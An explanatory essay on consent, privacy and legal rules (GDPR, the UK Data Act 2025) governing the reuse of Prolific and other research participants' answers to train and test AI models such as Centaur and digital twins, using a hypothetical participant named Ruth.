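Qian and colleagues describe Prolific as having some of the more advanced tools for handling sensitive content. When researchers set up a study, Prolific asks whether it includes "explicit or disturbing content" or "sensitive topics", gives them a space for keywords and points them to further guidance. One designer found it easier to add warnings there than on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a rival platform. Prolific also lets researchers recruit only people who have agreed to see sensitive material. Another designer left that filter off to get reactions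 from people who were still sensitive to the content.

Good tools are not enough if designers decide not to warn workers. Many designers feared that a warning would put people off or influence their answers, and more saw disclosure as a threat to the data than as a help. One described using vague language, such as telling people that a study collected opinions about a computer system. But another found that workers wrote shorter and vaguer answers when they had not been properly warned. A worker told one designer that a task had given him PTSD. These are designers' own accounts of their work, mostly from the United States, and they cannot show how common each practice is.

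The companion study, *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also included the workers who do the tasks. The researchers held individual design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and 3 representatives of crowdsourcing platforms. They showed participants possible warnings and controls and asked what they would want.

Workers mostly wanted specific warnings, although some cared more about the pay or whether a task looked fun. Designers worried about losing participants. One predicted most workers would hide sensitive tasks if they could, leaving too few people for a study. Another thought recruitment was the platform's problem because researchers were its customers. Some workers wanted platforms to impose consequences for inadequate warnings, but one designer disliked the idea of a platform scanning and judging their work.

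The sessions also exposed a weakness in tools like Prolific's, which rely on researchers to classify their own studies. The designers disagreed about what "sensitive" meant. One took it to mean private information about workers, and another thought of the warnings before films on Netflix. A third rarely read platforms' definitions, feeling able to recognise sensitive content without them. Researchers would find it easier to answer a question about AI training consistently if Prolific asked plainly whether anyone will use participants' answers to train a model.

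Prolific could add that question to the same setup page and show participants the answer, but it would still need a way to catch researchers who answered wrongly. Qian and colleagues note that workers can report tasks with distressing content to Prolific, which may review and remove them. Ruth could report a study that showed her violent images without warning, but she wouldn't know to report a company that trained a model on her answers without telling her.

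## Research answers reused to build and test AI models

Unlike developers who recruit people for AI work, researchers who reuse an old dataset often have no contact with the people in it, who may have answered years before anyone thought of training a model on their answers. Psychologists have already trained models on reused answers from tens of thousands of participants.

### Psych-101 and Centaur

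In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model Meta had released for public download, on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments.

The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions, the options, each choice and its result. During training they scored the model only on how well it predicted the human choices. They set aside the data from a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted those people's choices better than Llama did, and better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment.

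marcelbinz's *Psych-101*, the dataset's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. A separate test set has a stricter licence, and Hugging Face asks users for contact details before they can open it.

Binz and colleagues do not mention recruitment platforms when they explain how they chose and transcribed the 160 experiments, so it is unclear how many recruited participants on Prolific. Psych-101 is therefore better evidence about psychology in general than about Prolific's participants.

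Little is known about the original consent either. Experiments were included only if their choice-by-choice data was already public. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the 2025 journal version, adds that the individual studies obtained ethics approval "as required". Those approvals covered the original experiments, and many boards would have had no reason to think about language models. For example, the researchers cite a dataset by Bahrami and Navajas on a game with four options. According to a description from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), 975 people played such a game online in 2014 and consented to the experiment, but the description does not mention consent to any later use.

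### Twin-2K-500

The second dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), definitely came from Prolific. The researchers wanted to test "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. On 29 January 2025 they began recruiting a sample of US residents that was representative by age, sex and ethnicity. The first survey drew 2,509 complete responses, and 2,058 people finished all four surveys. They answered 500 questions and then repeated some of them, which took about 2.4 hours in total and earned them $37 each.

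To make a digital twin, the researchers put a participant's questions and answers into a file, give the file to a language model and ask it to answer other questions as that person would. They hold back some of the person's real answers to check the model's answers against. Because people don't always answer the same question the same way, the fourth survey repeated the held-back questions. Participants' two sets of answers matched with an average accuracy of about 82%, a realistic target for the twins.

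The questions covered religion, political party and income, and included scales for depression and anxiety. The ethics board still exempted the study as one involving "benign behavioral interventions" with adults. That description covers what happened to people while they were answering, but publishing a long psychological profile of each person carries a different risk.

Toubia and colleagues told participants that the survey was the first of four and that they would earn a bonus for finishing them all. Their account of recruitment does not make clear whether the consent form also mentioned language models or public release. They designed the dataset for digital twins, so they could easily have mentioned both.

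Anyone can download the full dataset from Hugging Face. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), it had about 15,000 downloads, and researchers can use a "Twin ID" to match its participants to a second, more detailed dataset. Adding data to a profile makes it more useful but also makes the participant easier to recognise.

### Asking before release

*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) recruited US residents on Prolific to play games from several branches of psychology, so that a model could learn to predict one person's choices across different tasks. Before releasing the data, the researchers let everyone opt out. Ten of the 601 participants did, and the public version covers the other 591. An opt-out is weaker than asking each person to agree, because it counts silence as agreement, but it removed less than 2% of participants from the dataset.

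Other projects have relied on broader consent wording. *The RW3D* (2023) describes a survey of emotions during the pandemic, which began with 2,500 British participants on Prolific and returned to the same people in 2021 and 2022. They agreed to share their data "for research purposes". A company could argue that training a model is research, though a participant could reasonably say that she had university research in mind. The researchers also state that they collected no personal data, although they contacted the same people each year through Prolific. Prolific itself says that answers filed under its IDs are personal data.

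Researchers can at least choose a licence that matches what they told participants. For *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026), which has no documented link to Prolific, researchers told participants that their data would serve research purposes only, and they offer the dataset for non-commercial use. The licence for Psych-101 contains no such limit.

### The legal test for reuse

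Suppose the university behind Ruth's sleep study wants to pass its data to a company that is building a sleep-coaching chatbot.

The university must first work out whether the data is still personal. It is personal while the Prolific IDs are attached, and even after the university deletes them, Ruth's age, town and diagnosis might still identify her. If nothing in the data identifies her, the university can share the answers.

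If the data is still personal, purpose limitation applies, so the new use must be compatible with the original one. Under the GDPR, controllers must consider how closely the two purposes are connected, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is, what the consequences might be and what safeguards exist. A second university study of sleep would probably be compatible, but using the data for a commercial chatbot would be harder to justify, because Ruth gave her health information to a university.

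Both the EU and the UK treat reusing data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the controller has suitable safeguards. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial and whoever funds it. The company could therefore rely on this rule even if it makes a profit, but only for research. Testing whether a model can predict insomnia from bedtimes could qualify, but adding Ruth's answers to the training data of a finished product probably would not.

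If the controller's legal ground for collecting the data was consent, the Act does not automatically treat research as a compatible use, and the controller would normally need new consent. British universities usually rely on their public task instead, and ask for consent as a matter of research ethics. A company that ran the sleep study itself would be more likely to face this restriction. Because Ruth's data reveals her epilepsy, anyone who uses it also needs a separate legal condition for health data, such as explicit consent or research in the public interest.

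The Act also allows broad consent, which means people can agree to an area of scientific research when nobody can fully identify its purposes in advance. The request must meet recognised ethical standards and, where possible, let people agree to only part of the research. Ruth could agree to "research on sleep and epilepsy", for example, but "research" with no subject would probably not be specific enough.

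Finally, the university must tell Ruth about the new purpose before using her answers for it. The Act makes an exception for research if telling people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the university would then have to protect them in other ways, including by publishing the information. The exception seems unlikely to cover a recent Prolific study, because the team can message participants through the platform.

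These research provisions came into force on 5 February 2026. EU law supports similar conclusions, but less clearly. The GDPR's preamble supports privately funded research and consent to areas of research, but its binding articles define neither. Unlike UK law, EU law has no disproportionate-effort exception for a controller that collected the data directly from participants, so a university in Berlin would have to tell Ruth about the reuse, but one in Leeds might not. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would define scientific research and allow it to have commercial aims.

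Neither version necessarily binds an American university that surveys Americans, as Columbia did for Twin-2K-500.

### Arguments over reuse

The best argument for reuse is that it gets more knowledge from answers people have already given. Binz and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which fewer than 100 participants chose between products rated by experts. Using Centaur and another language model, they found a strategy that explained the choices better than any of the three in the original study. Their method would ordinarily have required a large new experiment. They also suggest testing experiments on Centaur first, which could reduce the number of people needed.

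How much repeated testing this saves depends on how closely the models resemble people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants. Giving a model details about a participant, such as age, nationality, education and diagnosis, made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person's answers. A model may therefore help researchers plan a study, but they still need people to find out whether the result is true.

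Supporters of reuse can also fairly say that removing names makes the risk low for much of Psych-101, since nobody is likely to recognise Ruth from which of two slot machines she preferred. That argument is weaker for Psych-201, which attaches ages, nationalities, questionnaire answers and some clinical diagnoses to the choices. Even the choices alone carry some personal information. Asano and colleagues found that a person's behaviour in one task helped their model predict what the same person did in another.

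Critics can reply that people who agree to a study have not agreed to help build a commercial product. Toubia and colleagues name several companies that sell answers from simulated customers, including Synthetic Users and Ipsos, and expect businesses to benefit from better simulations. A participant might gladly help a psychologist but not these companies. Researchers can answer that they cannot foresee every use of open data. This is a good defence for a 2014 experiment, but a poor one for a dataset built for AI from the start. Asking participants would not necessarily ruin the sample, judging by the ten people who left Cross-Psych-101 and the majority who opted in to AI training in Treiman and colleagues' experiment.

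Another objection is that participants get no share of the value they create. The University of Waterloo tells researchers that they should recognise or reward participants' contributions. It cites the psychologist Ilka Gleibs, who argued in 2016 that crowdsourcing had turned researchers and participants into something like employers and contractors, with researchers holding more power over pay. A researcher could reply that participants in Twin-2K-500 earned about $15 an hour, and that one person's answers add very little to a dataset of 2,058 people. Royalties would also require someone to keep records of participants' identities. But a fixed payment is easier to defend if people know how their answers will be used. Prolific's AI taskers typically earn more per study, and someone whose answers to an ordinary survey are later used to train a model has no chance to ask for the higher pay.

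Harm to groups is harder to deal with through consent. If a model learned that people with epilepsy avoid risks, an insurer or employer could use that pattern against Ruth even if she had never joined Prolific. Removing names would not protect her, and the participants could not consent on her behalf. This harm is still mostly hypothetical because personal details currently add so little to predictions, but an ethics board could reasonably ask about it before approving a public dataset that includes diagnoses. Leaving groups out also has a drawback. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 leans heavily towards Western, educated and wealthy populations, so a model trained on it may describe everyone else badly.

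### A test of anonymity

Interviews can reveal who took part even without names. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examines the 125 interviews with scientists. Twenty-four of them mentioned a publication, and Li used widely available AI tools to link six of those interviews to specific works. Each match narrowed the interviewee down to the work's authors. Some of the works were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee.

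Anthropic had removed some details before publishing the interviews. Li checked the six matches by hand against the publications, but not against a list of participants. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a later study that also examined Anthropic's interviews, warns that such matches remain uncertain even after human review. A wrong match could also harm someone by attributing the interview to a person who never gave it.

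The scientists had reasons to want privacy. Some had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills, and others described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce, a different group, had assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so they could easily have expected more protection than that.

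Li does not say how Anthropic recruited the interviewees, so the case is not evidence about Prolific's participants. Scientists are also unusually easy to trace because they publish descriptions of their work. Ruth's bedtimes would be much less likely to identify her. But if a survey asked her to describe her week, and she mentioned her job, her seizures and the choir she runs, a similar search might find her. Twin-2K-500 contains several questions that people answered in their own words, and a careful researcher would check those answers or leave them out before publication. Prolific's ban on re-identification offers limited protection, because a stranger who downloads a public dataset may never have accepted Prolific's terms.

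### Ruth deletes her account

Suppose the sleep team puts its data online without the Prolific IDs, and a company uses it to train a chatbot. Ruth reads about the chatbot, objects and deletes her Prolific account, but the university still has its copy of the data.

If Ruth asks the university to remove her answers, it can find them only if it still has her Prolific ID or something else that identifies her. Ohio University's *Using Third Party/Crowdsourcing Platforms for Participant Recruitment and Study Distribution* suggests telling participants that the team will delete the link between the ID and the answers as soon as possible. Deleting the link protects Ruth from being identified, but the team may then be unable to tell which answers to remove. The GDPR allows this, and it also lets a university refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair its research. Ruth should therefore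 write to the university before she closes her account, while she can still look up her ID and the study's name.

Ruth's data is harder to remove from the public dataset. The university could take down its own file or replace it with one that leaves her out, but it could not delete copies on other people's computers. Twin-2K-500 is popular, so there could be thousands of these copies.

The trained model has no row for Ruth. When Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, they used all the training participants' data together to adjust a small set of new parameters, so no parameter belongs to any one person. They could retrain the model without one person's data in about five days on a single graphics processor. Retraining a large commercial model would cost far more, and people who had downloaded an earlier version would still have it.

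A digital twin is easier to remove, because the language model reads the person's answers from a file each time. Deleting that file deletes that copy of the twin, though other people may have copies. Ruth's best chance to refuse is before the data goes online, which is when Asano and colleagues offered their participants the choice.
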